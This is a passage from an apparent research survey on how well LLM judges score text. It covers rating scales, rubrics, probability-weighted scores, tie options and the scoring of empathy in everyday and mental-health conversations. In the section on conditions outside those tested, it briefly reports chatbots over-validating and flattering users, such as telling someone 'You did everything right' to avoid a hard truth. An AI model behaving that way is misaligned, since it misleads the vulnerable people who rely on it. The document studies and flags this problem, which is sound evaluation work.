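| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made almost no difference. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement and raised the scores by 7.4% of full marks. Without the official answer, a judge has to work out the right answer before it can grade. The judges could apparently do this on one mathematics question and one civics question, where they separated strong answers from weak ones as well as before. On questions that only the official answer could settle, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of its previous size. The judges' reasoning effort, which had hardly mattered before, also began to matter.

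The lesson applies fairly directly to citation accuracy, because the cited document serves as the official answer. It applies less directly to empathy, which has no official answer. The closest comparison in Lin's experiment is the essays, three of which had no official answer to remove. Under every condition, even with a 26-level rubric, the judges' scores for the six models' essays differed by no more than 4% of full marks. No human marked the essays, so either they were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. Lin's finding that criteria are redundant therefore rests on questions with a right answer, and it doesn't justify skipping the rubric when scoring empathy.

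Adding a rubric doesn't guarantee better scores either. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried a rubric-style wording of their prompts with two judges, three datasets and two scales. It did worse than their plain wording in all twelve combinations, and the average correlation with human scores fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Both judges were small models that can run on local hardware, and a stronger judge might follow the longer instructions better. A rewritten item still needs testing against human ratings, like any other change to the prompt.

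### Does the numeric range matter?

Li and colleagues tested this directly by having twelve graduate students and six judge models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used the different scales in separate sessions, usually at least a week apart. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B, all of which now have successors. For each item, Li and colleagues averaged the human scores and the judge scores separately, then calculated the absolute-agreement ICC between the two sets of averages. The last two columns of the table below show how reliable each group's average was on the 0–5 scale.

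| What the raters scored (benchmark) | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 | Human panel | Judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.949 | 0.957 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.930 | 0.573 |
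| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 0.899 | 0.632 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.957 | 0.944 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a 0–5 scale gives the closest agreement overall and a 0–10 scale the weakest. The table supports this for their data, but the conclusion is a poor general rule because the best scale varied by category. Agreement was highest on 0–10 for chatbot answers, the category closest to most developers' work, and on 0–100 for sentence similarity.

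The differences are also small for the amount of data, and Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them. Treating the ICC as an ordinary correlation gives a rough 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.89 around the pooled 0.853, which includes the results for the other two scales. For MT-Bench, with 25 items, the interval around 0.570 runs from about 0.24 to 0.78. Because every scale had the same items, a paired test could detect smaller differences, but Li and colleagues do not report one. When only the temperature changed, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, Gemini's agreement on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst scales in the pooled results.

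Some of the weakness of the 0–10 scale may come from the human raters. The six men in the study agreed with each other less on 0–10 (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904), while the six women's agreement hardly changed (0.932 and 0.933). With so few raters, one or two people who used the 0–10 scale oddly could produce that pattern.

Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5, which is as fine a distinction as 74 out of 100. They therefore tested the numeric range but not the number of steps, and their results don't show whether five permitted scores are better than ten.

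The more useful finding is that the human average was much more reliable than the judge average on chatbot answers and summaries. The human panel was twice as large, but the Spearman–Brown formula suggests that six of the students would still have reached a reliability of about 0.82 on the chatbot answers and 0.87 on the summaries, compared with 0.63 and 0.57 for the judges. The gap was also large on the other two scales, so a different range would not have closed it.

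Liu and colleagues compared five scoring ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, across 30 combinations of dataset and judge, and each range came out best at least once. For the best single judge on each dataset, scores on a 1–5 scale correlated slightly better with human scores than those on a 1–10 scale for helpfulness (0.41 against 0.38) and dialogue quality (0.47 against 0.45). For summaries, 1–10 was clearly better (0.57 against 0.47).

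The best scale for a task is hard to identify in advance. When Liu and colleagues chose the scoring method on one part of the data and tested it on another, the average correlation was 0.187. Always using 1–10 gave 0.181, and choosing with hindsight would have given 0.257, so most of the apparent benefit of a tailored scale disappeared on new data. A team with a few hundred human ratings would probably do better to pick a scale it can describe and keep to it.

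### Favourite numbers

A 101-point scale gives fine-grained scores only if the judge uses many of its points. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. All 15 scores it gave to a shared set of answers were either 3.5 or 7.5, and across 150 gradings it used only two other values, both rarely. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so a developer who read only those would not have noticed that the judge was in effect marking pass or fail.

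Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, studied such habits by giving GPT-5-mini some deliberately awkward ranges. Asked to score between 6.2 and 7.2, it gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, although the maximum was 7.2. On a range from 0 to 5 it had given the maximum 78.9% of the time. A 7.0 looks like a near-perfect mark, but it is only 80% of the way up that range:

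(7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.80

Ranges that people would use in practice also change the results. When Kim and colleagues switched from 0–5 to 0–10, keeping the texts, instructions and judge the same, and converted the scores to percentages, the average on a set of writing tasks fell from 89.9 to 84.5. On a set of real user queries, 13.7% of individual scores moved by more than ten percentage points, which is too far for rounding to explain. Some of this may be the variation that comes from running any judge twice. Across all the alternative ranges, shifts this large were more common on tasks that called for judgement (19.9% of cases) than on tasks with a checkable answer (11.8%).

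The rankings were much more stable than the scores. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score eight models' answers on two benchmarks using six ranges, and the order of the models never changed, even where the average score fell by almost ten points. The range therefore matters most to a developer who applies a cut-off or compares average scores from before and after a change of scale.

One simple remedy is to define the highest and lowest scores. Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. The share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 range that differed by more than ten points from those on 0–5 fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on open-ended requests, where "perfect" is less clear. Listing the permitted scores helped less. Kim and colleagues did not test a scale with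 a description for every point, which would be the natural next step for a quality like empathy.

The effect of changing the scale also depends on the judge. Changing it from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 shifted 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than ten points, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's, and 99.1% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Before treating small differences on a long scale as meaningful, a developer should at least count how many different scores the judge gives.

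### Probability-weighted scores

A developer can also get finer scores without asking for them. Before a judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Suppose these are 0.2 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5. The usual method records the most likely score, 4. Probability weighting records the average:

0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1

The method became well known in 2023 through G-Eval, an early system for scoring text with GPT-4. Its main attraction is breaking ties. If a second reply gets probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for scores of 3, 4 and 5, its most likely score is also 4, but its average is 3.9. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues formally that two different sets of probabilities can have the same most likely score but different averages.

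On the whole, the evidence suggests that the extra decimals reflect differences in quality, because they bring the judge's ranking closer to the human one, which noise alone would not do. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average of the judge's score distribution consistently outperformed the most likely score, both for single ratings and for comparisons. Liu and colleagues found the same in most of their runs with newer small judges.

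The average of 4.1 still isn't a measurement to one decimal place. A judge that puts 0.9 on a 4 and 0.1 on a 5 also averages 4.1, although its probabilities are much more concentrated on one score. An average can even land on a score to which the judge gives no probability. Suppose a judge can't determine whether "it" in the leaflet refers to a fixed waking time or to a sleeping pill. On one reading the leaflet fully supports the chatbot's sentence, and on the other it doesn't support it at all. If the judge puts 0.5 on a 5 and 0.5 on a 1, the average is 3, which a reader would take to mean "partly supported". This 3 reflects only the judge's uncertainty, and the developer would do better to send the citation to a person.

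Liu and colleagues show that the judge's average is the best single number to report, with the smallest expected squared error, when it matches the average score humans would give to such replies. They did not establish that the probabilities of real judges meet this condition. A developer can test it by collecting replies that the judge scored at around 4.1 and around 3.9 and checking whether human raters give the first group higher scores on average. Until that is tested, it is reasonable to use the decimals to order replies, but they are poor evidence that one chatbot is 0.2 points kinder than another.

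Probability weighting also works less well if the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring. After it has written three sentences in favour of a 4, nearly all the probability is on the 4, so the average and the most likely score are almost the same. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that leaving out the written reasoning improved accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judges, by 6.5 percentage points when they used the average and by 1.4 when they used the most likely score. Their experiments predate the current generation of models, so the effect of leaving out the reasoning needs checking again with any new judge.

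### Pairwise choice and the case for ties

A judge that must pick a winner will pick one even when two replies are equally kind, and its choice then often depends on the order of the replies. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the newest MiniMax model tested, M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32%. Many teams therefore run each comparison twice, once in each order, and count a win only if both verdicts agree.

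Removing ties from the test data can hide the problem. For one of its four datasets, the same study dropped every pair that most human raters had called a tie. This is convenient if the judge can't answer "tie", but the resulting accuracy figure covers only the pairs on which people could see a difference.

Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Generation to Collaboration* that judges should be able to answer with a tie when comparing replies for empathy. Their method, 3EM-Ranker, shows a judge model a patient's question and two replies, and lets it answer that both are equally empathic. Three men who had been treated for prostate cancer compared doctors' replies with AI-written ones in the same way. Alignment between the judge and the patients was 0.57 with Qwen3 and 0.55 with Llama 3. An earlier study of a two-option version reported 0.23.

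This comparison can't show that the tie option caused the improvement, because the studies also differed in other ways. The option can't have changed many of the judges' verdicts there, since both judges preferred the AI-written replies to the doctors' over 90% of the time. Better judge models or different human raters could explain much of the gain. A proper test would give the same judge and raters the same pairs, with and without the option.

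The better argument for allowing ties comes from Luo and colleagues' comparison of two similar sets of replies, one written from scratch by a Llama model and the other written by doctors and edited by the same model to sound warmer. The Qwen3 judge preferred each set in 27% of pairs, and the remaining 46% were ties or unclassified answers. The Llama 3 judge could also call ties but never did, and it preferred the replies written from scratch in 67.5% of pairs and the edited ones in 32.5%. Qwen3's results suggest that the two methods are equally empathic, while Llama 3's suggest that writing from scratch wins about twice as often. Luo and colleagues looked at the pairs that Qwen3 called ties and agreed that they were very similar.

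A tie option is worth including in pairwise comparisons of empathy, as the counterpart of the "maybe" option that Guerdan and colleagues recommend. Judges differ in how readily they use it, so a developer should compare their tie rates with those of human raters who had the same option. The developer should also report ties separately, because dropping them would turn 6 wins, 4 losses and 90 ties into a 60% win rate.

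## Scoring empathy in everyday conversation

Psychologists often treat empathy as a trait, a person's tendency to understand and share what others feel, and measure it with questionnaires. One scale consists of a single statement, "I am an empathetic person." A judge model can rate *empathic communication*, meaning how a reply acknowledges and responds to someone's feelings, because that is in the text. It can't rate a trait from a chat log, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot has such a trait.

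In people, too, trait empathy and expressed empathy appear to be only weakly related. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 people in the US to comfort an AI that was playing someone in trouble, such as a woman laid off at 52. GPT-4o then scored their messages. Participants' answers to two trait questionnaires explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their overall scores. After their chats, 87% believed they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but GPT-4o rated only 9% as having done so effectively. The size of that gap depends on how strictly GPT-4o scores. The weak relationship with the questionnaire answers is harder to attribute to the scoring, because noisy scores can hide a weak relationship but are unlikely to hide a strong one.

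### Four ways to ask about it

The main evidence on using judge models to score empathy comes from the study by Kumar and colleagues cited in earlier sections, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It covers four frameworks, each a set of questions with its own collection of conversations. The lengths below are medians.

| Framework | Conversations | Sample question | Scale |
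|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues (2018) | Two crowdworkers chat about an emotional situation (5 turns, 75 words) | Did the responses show an understanding of the person's feelings? | 1–5 |
| EPITOME (2020) | A post on a Reddit mental health forum and one reply (2 turns, 72 words) | "Does the response make an attempt to explore the seeker's experiences and feelings?" | 0–2 |
| Perceived Empathy (2024) | A personal story and one written reply (2 turns, 226 words) | How far would the response make the person feel understood? | 1–7 |
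| Lend an Ear (2025) | A four-minute live chat with an AI playing someone with a problem at work (13 turns, 385 words) | "To what extent did the supporter dismiss their partner's emotions?" | 1–5 |

Empathetic Dialogues has one question about empathy, one about relevance and one about fluency. EPITOME divides empathy into expressing warmth ("emotional reactions"), asking about the person's experience ("explorations") and conveying an understanding of it ("interpretations"). Perceived Empathy has nine questions. For six of them, the rater predicts whether the recipient would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen. The experts' answers to most of the nine questions overlapped so heavily that those questions may not measure separate qualities. Lend an Ear has three questions about things a supporter should do (validate emotions, encourage elaboration, paraphrase to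 show understanding) and three about things to avoid (giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, dismissing emotions).

The chatbot's reply to the sleepless user would score well on EPITOME's question about warmth but get a 0 for explorations, because it doesn't ask her anything. Lend an Ear treats the reply's tip about waking times as a fault, but the same tip would raise the reply's rating on Perceived Empathy's question about practical advice.

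### Who rated what

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each collection. For the three older collections, they drew 10 from the quarter that crowdworkers had rated highest, 10 from the lowest quarter and 30 from the middle, to include both good and bad support. Three experts answered all 21 questions, giving 1,050 ratings each (50 × 21) and 3,150 in total. Three judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced another 3,150. The 2,844 crowd ratings came from the original datasets, except those for Lend an Ear, which came from crowdworkers the team recruited.

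The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They worked from a brief overview and the same questions as the crowd. The judge models were given more guidance. Their prompt began with the team's long guide to empathic communication, which included the instruction "Validate First, Solve Later", followed by three examples with expert scores. Crowdworkers had at most an hour of training (for EPITOME) or a few examples (for Lend an Ear). The comparison between judge and crowd therefore favors the models, which were given the experts' theory when most crowdworkers were not.

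### Which questions worked

The weighted kappas given earlier, 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are medians across all 21 questions. For the crowd, the preprint reports a median of 0.33 in its results but 0.20 in its discussion. The 0.20 looks like an error, because the median of the 21 individual figures is 0.33.

The supplement has a second, lower set of results for all three judges. With the same style of prompt, the median across the 21 questions is 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. The preprint doesn't explain the difference. These figures may compare the judge with each expert separately; the caption allows this reading. If so, they are the fairer ones to compare with agreement between pairs of experts. On these figures, Gemini and Claude come close to expert agreement, but GPT-4o doesn't.

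The medians also hide large differences between questions.

| Question (framework) | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Effort put into the reply (Perceived Empathy) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
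| Turning to oneself (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Each figure is based on 50 conversations. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, an observed 0.60 has a 95% interval of about 0.39 to 0.75, so gaps of 0.1 between questions could easily be due to chance. The larger gap between the top and bottom of the table is harder to explain that way.

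Raters agreed most when they could point to something in the text. Someone who encourages elaboration usually asks a question, and advice usually includes phrases like "try this" or "you should". Showing understanding has no such marker, and the experts often disagreed about it. Kumar and colleagues add that raters can't observe intentions in a transcript, so questions that depend on intentions encourage guesswork.

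That explanation doesn't cover every row. For Perceived Empathy, the experts and the judge rated how much effort the responder put into the reply. Effort is no more visible than intention, yet their ratings agreed well, probably because both relied on length. If so, they would have agreed just as well even if length were a misleading cue. A developer who finds a high kappa on a question like this should check whether padding the reply raises its score.

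Across the 21 questions, the judge tended to agree more with the experts where the experts agreed more with each other (the two sets of kappas correlate at 0.67). Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, concluded in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that judge models "are only as reliable as the framework is". The clearest exception is the question about dismissing emotions, where the experts agreed moderately with each other but the judge hardly agreed with them at all. In the supplement, all three models, not just Gemini, scored between 0.05 and 0.14 on this question, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning first. A developer would have to read the cases to find out whether the judges missed dismissive remarks or saw too many.

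### "We all wish things were different"

In one of the Lend an Ear conversations, the supporter answers a complaint about work with "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. Kumar and colleagues quote explanations from crowdworkers, one of whom agreed. Another thought the sentence validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged elaboration, and a fourth thought it demonstrated understanding.

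In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts' median rating marked as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in the response. No two experts disagreed in this way. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers give the supporter credit for meaning well. That would also help explain why the crowd's average ratings were often higher than the experts'. On EPITOME, for example, crowdworkers found a strong expression of understanding in 50% of conversations, and experts found one in 20%.

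The judge's own instructions make the crowdworkers' confusion more understandable. The guide in the prompt recommends "We all need help sometimes" as an empathic response to someone who feels they should be coping by now. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) uses a list of supportive tactics that includes "Everyone has feelings like this" as an example of validation. Like "we all wish things were different", both sentences tell the person that others are in the same position. The difference may be that these two give the person permission to feel bad, while "we all wish things were different" discourages further discussion. A rubric could explain this difference and show a dismissive and a validating version side by side, so that the judge doesn't have to infer the boundary from ambiguous wording.

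Zhan and colleagues also retested the Lend an Ear questions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, using the same 50 conversations and the same experts. They gave the judge example phrases for each question ("Don't worry about it" for dismissing emotions), had it score every supporter message separately, and averaged the scores for each conversation. Mean agreement across the six questions was 0.58, close to Gemini's 0.60. Agreement on dismissing emotions rose from 0.17 to 0.35, still the lowest of the six, while agreement on encouraging elaboration, the highest in the original study, fell from 0.86 to 0.54. Because the model, the wording and the unit of scoring all changed, it is unclear which change caused these differences. A team that plans to use one of these questions should therefore measure agreement for its own judge and prompt, even if the published figure is high.

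### The people who received the replies

The strongest challenge to the headline claim comes from the recipients' own answers. In the Perceived Empathy collection, the people who had told their stories also answered the six questions about whether the reply made them feel understood, validated and so on. The crowd's ratings agreed with these answers at a median weighted kappa of 0.33, and the experts' ratings at only 0.11. A judge that follows the experts presumably agrees with the recipients little better than the experts do.

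Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd's advantage may not be real. Recipients mostly gave ratings at the top of the scale, from 5 to 7, perhaps out of politeness, and crowdworkers were generous too. When two groups both inflate their ratings, those ratings will be similar even if the groups notice different things.

A difference in severity could account for the whole gap, as an invented example shows. Suppose four recipients score replies 5, 6, 6 and 7, and the experts score the same replies 2, 3, 3 and 4. The experts rank the replies exactly as the recipients do, but score each one three points lower. The average squared disagreement is 9, compared with 10 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 9/10 = 0.10. A crowd that scored each reply only one point below the recipients would get 1 − 1/2 = 0.50. The crowd's kappa is higher only because it is less severe than the experts,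 not because it knows more about how the recipients felt. The same difference in severity lowers agreement between the crowd and the experts, so some of what looks like poor judgement in the crowd may be leniency.

A competing explanation is that experts and judges apply a theory of empathy that recipients don't share. Under this theory, which was included in the judge's prompt, unsolicited advice is a fault and paraphrasing is a strength. But a person who felt better after reading "you'll get through this" isn't wrong about that. Even if politeness inflated the recipients' ratings, it doesn't follow that the experts' lower ratings are correct.

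The coaching experiment offers some evidence on whether lay people hold a different theory. Kumar and colleagues showed 150 untrained observers pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard. GPT-4o had already given each conversation an overall score on a scale from −12 to 12, calculated by subtracting the scores for the three undesirable behaviours from those for the three desirable ones.

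| Gap in the judge's scores | Observers who chose the higher-scored conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% |
| 5 points | 73% |
| 10 points | 93% |

The observers' overall ranking of 150 conversations also correlated with the judge's scores at 0.75. Lay people and the judge therefore largely agree about which conversations are better when the difference is big, as one would expect if they differ more in how harshly they score than in what they prefer. When the judge's scores differed by one point, the observers agreed with it only about as often as chance would predict. These results therefore give a developer no evidence that a reader comparing two conversations would notice a one-point gain from a new chatbot.

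Still, the observers were guessing at the feelings of a person in trouble who was played by an AI, so there were no real feelings to guess. The researchers had also picked conversations evenly from the worst to the best, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The experiment makes shared inflation more plausible but doesn't rule out the other explanation for real recipients. A rank correlation between the experts' ratings and the recipients' reports would be a better test than kappa, because it ignores how harshly each group rates. An even better test would have recipients choose between two replies to their own message. Until someone runs that test, a judge's score is good evidence that a reply follows experts' advice on supportive communication, but weak evidence that the person felt supported.

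### Outside the tested conditions

All 200 conversations had human supporters, whereas most developers want to score chatbots, whose replies tend to fall in a different part of the scale. When Zhan and colleagues scored the human supporters' messages in the Lend an Ear conversations, they averaged 1.98 out of 5 for validating emotions and 2.29 for dismissing them. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model given a simple instruction to respond empathically, got 3.76 and 1.17. If nearly every chatbot reply gets a 1 for dismissing emotions, a judge that detects dismissal and one that doesn't will produce almost the same scores. A team would need to collect or write some dismissive chatbot replies to tell the two judges apart.

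The conversations were also short, in English and between strangers. A friend can refer to a shared past, and a companion app may talk to the same person for months. Over longer conversations, replies that look good one at a time can become tiresome. Zhan and colleagues found that after using a tactic such as giving advice, chatbots used it again in their next message 50–56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters. The chatbots were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long since replaced. In 69 of the conversations, users who got more repetitive support were less willing to use the system again (a correlation of −0.29), but this was the only significant result among the eight tested.

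A message's effect on the recipient also depends on things outside the text. In earlier experiments that Kumar and colleagues cite, people felt less heard once they learned that an AI wrote the message. A judge that sees only the text will give it the same score whether or not the recipient knows this.

Some replies may also score well because they flatter the user. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Groh warns of "over-validation", such as a chatbot telling someone "You did everything right" to avoid a hard truth. That sentence would not lose points on any of the 21 questions, and it might gain some on the one about validating emotions. A developer who trains a chatbot to raise these scores needs a separate check for flattery.

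The judges in the main study date from early 2025 or before. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared the newer Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 with clinically trained raters, but on a different rubric for emotional support. Repeating the original test with a current model would take little work, because Kumar and colleagues have published their data and code. But a newer model may have seen the published expert ratings during training, so a team should add some newly rated conversations before trusting an improvement.

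## Scoring emotional support in mental-health and medical settings

Suppose the sleepless user adds that she has stopped taking her antidepressant because it left her groggy, and the chatbot replies, "That makes complete sense. You know your own body best." She may well like this reply, but a clinician would worry, because stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse. A high empathy score for the reply could be accurate without showing whether the reply was good for her. In clinical settings, a developer needs to know how well a judge model rates warmth and how well it detects harmful content, and the evidence on detecting harm is much worse.

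### Warm replies with bad advice

For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 US mental-health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had one answer from each of three language models, plus the most upvoted therapist answer from the forum. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing who wrote it. They also marked whether it gave medical advice that only a licensed professional should give.

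| Author of the answer | Overall quality (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Share of ratings flagging medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 8% |
| Online therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 17% |

Llama 3.3 was the warmest of the models and had about twice as many flags as the other two. Warmth can't fully explain the flags, because the therapists scored lowest on empathy and had the most flags. Flagged passages also weren't necessarily harmful. Some suggested mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, which are common treatments, but the professionals wanted them adapted to the patient.

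Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) separate warmth from accuracy more cleanly in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained a small DeepSeek model further on ordinary chatbot conversations, once with the original answers and once with the answers rewritten to sound warm. A GPT-4o judge scored the empathy of the model's counselling answers. The average score fell from 3.55 to 3.19 after training on the original answers, but rose to 4.49 after training on the warm ones. Accuracy on medical reasoning questions fell from 0.47 to 0.37 in both cases. A developer who tracked only the empathy score would have seen a large improvement in the warm version and missed its loss of accuracy.

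### What the judges missed in CounselBench

Li, Yao and colleagues also gave the answers and the rating questions to nine judge models. Most judges scored the answers higher than the professionals did, and often gave perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency. For toxicity, which here includes dismissive and stigmatising language, the professionals' average scores ranged from 1.36 for Llama 3.3's answers to 2.56 for the therapists'. The judges gave the lowest toxicity scores no matter who had written the answer. When asked to quote any toxic or incorrect sentences, most judges missed every one that at least two professionals had flagged.

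The study also found that every judge ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 for overall quality, while the professionals ranked it below. But the professionals' average scores were 3.26 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72). The judges found a difference where the professionals found none, which is less serious than reversing a real one.

The second part of CounselBench directly tests whether judge models can detect faults. Ten professionals wrote 120 questions, each intended to provoke one of six faults, such as recommending a specific drug or speculating about symptoms. Nine models answered the questions, and five other practitioners recorded whether each of the 1,080 answers had the intended fault. Eight judge models then attempted the same task, with a definition and an example of each fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest F1, 0.50, and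 GPT-5 scored 0.49.

Those figures are close to what a judge could get without reading the answers. The published rates average out to about 26.4% of answers having the fault. At that rate, a judge that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 2 × 0.264 / (1 + 0.264) = 0.42, and one that always answered "no" would be right 74% of the time, which equals the best accuracy of any judge in the test. If Claude's F1 of 0.50 and its accuracy of 70% both cover all the answers together, it caught about 57% of the faults, and more than half of the answers it flagged did not have the fault. Newer models have replaced these judges and may do better, but a developer would have to show that they do on cases like these.

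### MentalAlign-70k

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison called MentalAlign-70k. It consists of 1,000 counselling exchanges, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Raters scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, which fall into two groups. The *Cognitive Support Score* covers guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety. The *Affective Resonance Score* covers empathy, understanding and helpfulness (here, the capacity to reduce distress). Three experts with psychiatric training produced one set of 70,000 ratings (1,000 × 10 × 7), and four judge models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each produced another.

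Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all the conversations, then calculated two versions of the ICC. The first measures absolute agreement. The second, consistency, measures whether the judge and the experts order the nine models similarly, and is unaffected by steady leniency. The table gives the consistency ICC, with 95% intervals, for the least and most reliable judge on each attribute. Inflation is the judge's average score minus the experts'.

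| Attribute | Lowest ICC | Highest ICC | Inflation across the four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 (0.65 to 0.98) | 0.95 (0.74 to 0.98) | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 (0.66 to 0.96) | 0.92 (0.64 to 0.98) | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.31 (0.01 to 0.77) | 0.73 (0.39 to 0.99) | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.70) | 0.69 (0.33 to 0.96) | +0.12 to +0.25 |
| Empathy | 0.84 (0.33 to 0.89) | 0.91 (0.43 to 0.96) | +0.58 to +0.82 |
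| Helpfulness | 0.73 (0.27 to 0.83) | 0.90 (0.73 to 0.99) | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 (0.14 to 0.78) | 0.87 (0.64 to 0.94) | +0.03 to +0.40 |

The judges inflated empathy scores the most. GPT-4o gave an average of 4.78, compared with the experts' 3.96. The judges ranked the models in roughly the same order as the experts, but their absolute agreement on empathy was only 0.29 to 0.50. The ranking is also uncertain, because each ICC is calculated from nine models and the lower bounds of the intervals for empathy range from 0.33 to 0.48.

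The judges inflated safety scores only a little but were still unreliable on safety. Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety and relevance may take clinical expertise that the judges lack. The narrow range of safety scores may also be part of the reason, because an ICC falls when the things being rated hardly differ. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, while those for guidance ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. But a narrow range can't explain everything, because the nine models differed about as much on relevance as on understanding, and GPT-4o and o4-mini were far more reliable judges of understanding. Whatever the cause, these results give a developer little reason to trust the judges to pick the safer of two mostly safe chatbots.

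Scores for single replies are less accurate than the ICCs suggest. GPT-4o's mean squared error on empathy was 1.39, which is too large for averages over 1,000 conversations, so it must refer to individual ratings. GPT-4o rated empathy 0.82 points too high on average, which accounts for 0.82² = 0.67 of that error. Subtracting this inflation from every score would still leave 0.72, or a typical error of √0.72 = 0.85 points.

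Some of that error comes from the experts. They took 5 to 10 minutes per conversation to read ten replies and give 70 ratings, or about 4 to 9 seconds per rating. The reported total of 80 to 170 hours is about enough for one pass through the 1,000 conversations, so most replies probably had only one expert rater. Averaging over 1,000 conversations can remove much of the error caused by rushing, but that error remains in each individual rating.

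The amount of inflation also depends on the judge model. In *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote short speeches in which a doctor tells a patient about a diagnosis. GPT-4o rated the empathy of its own speeches significantly higher than four human raters did, whereas Claude 3.7's ratings did not differ significantly from the human ones. The human raters were members of the research team and scored only a small sample, so the study could have missed a modest bias in Claude.

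### When the judge runs out of scale

A lenient judge can still rank replies as long as it has room left at the top of the scale. She, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *EmplifAI*, built a Japanese dataset of short conversations between people with chronic illnesses and their supporters. They then had several models write such conversations for 100 situations. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the results from 1 to 5, and so did three crowdworkers per conversation. These are the scores for general empathy:

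| Model that wrote the conversations | Judge's average | Crowdworkers' average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | Undefined |
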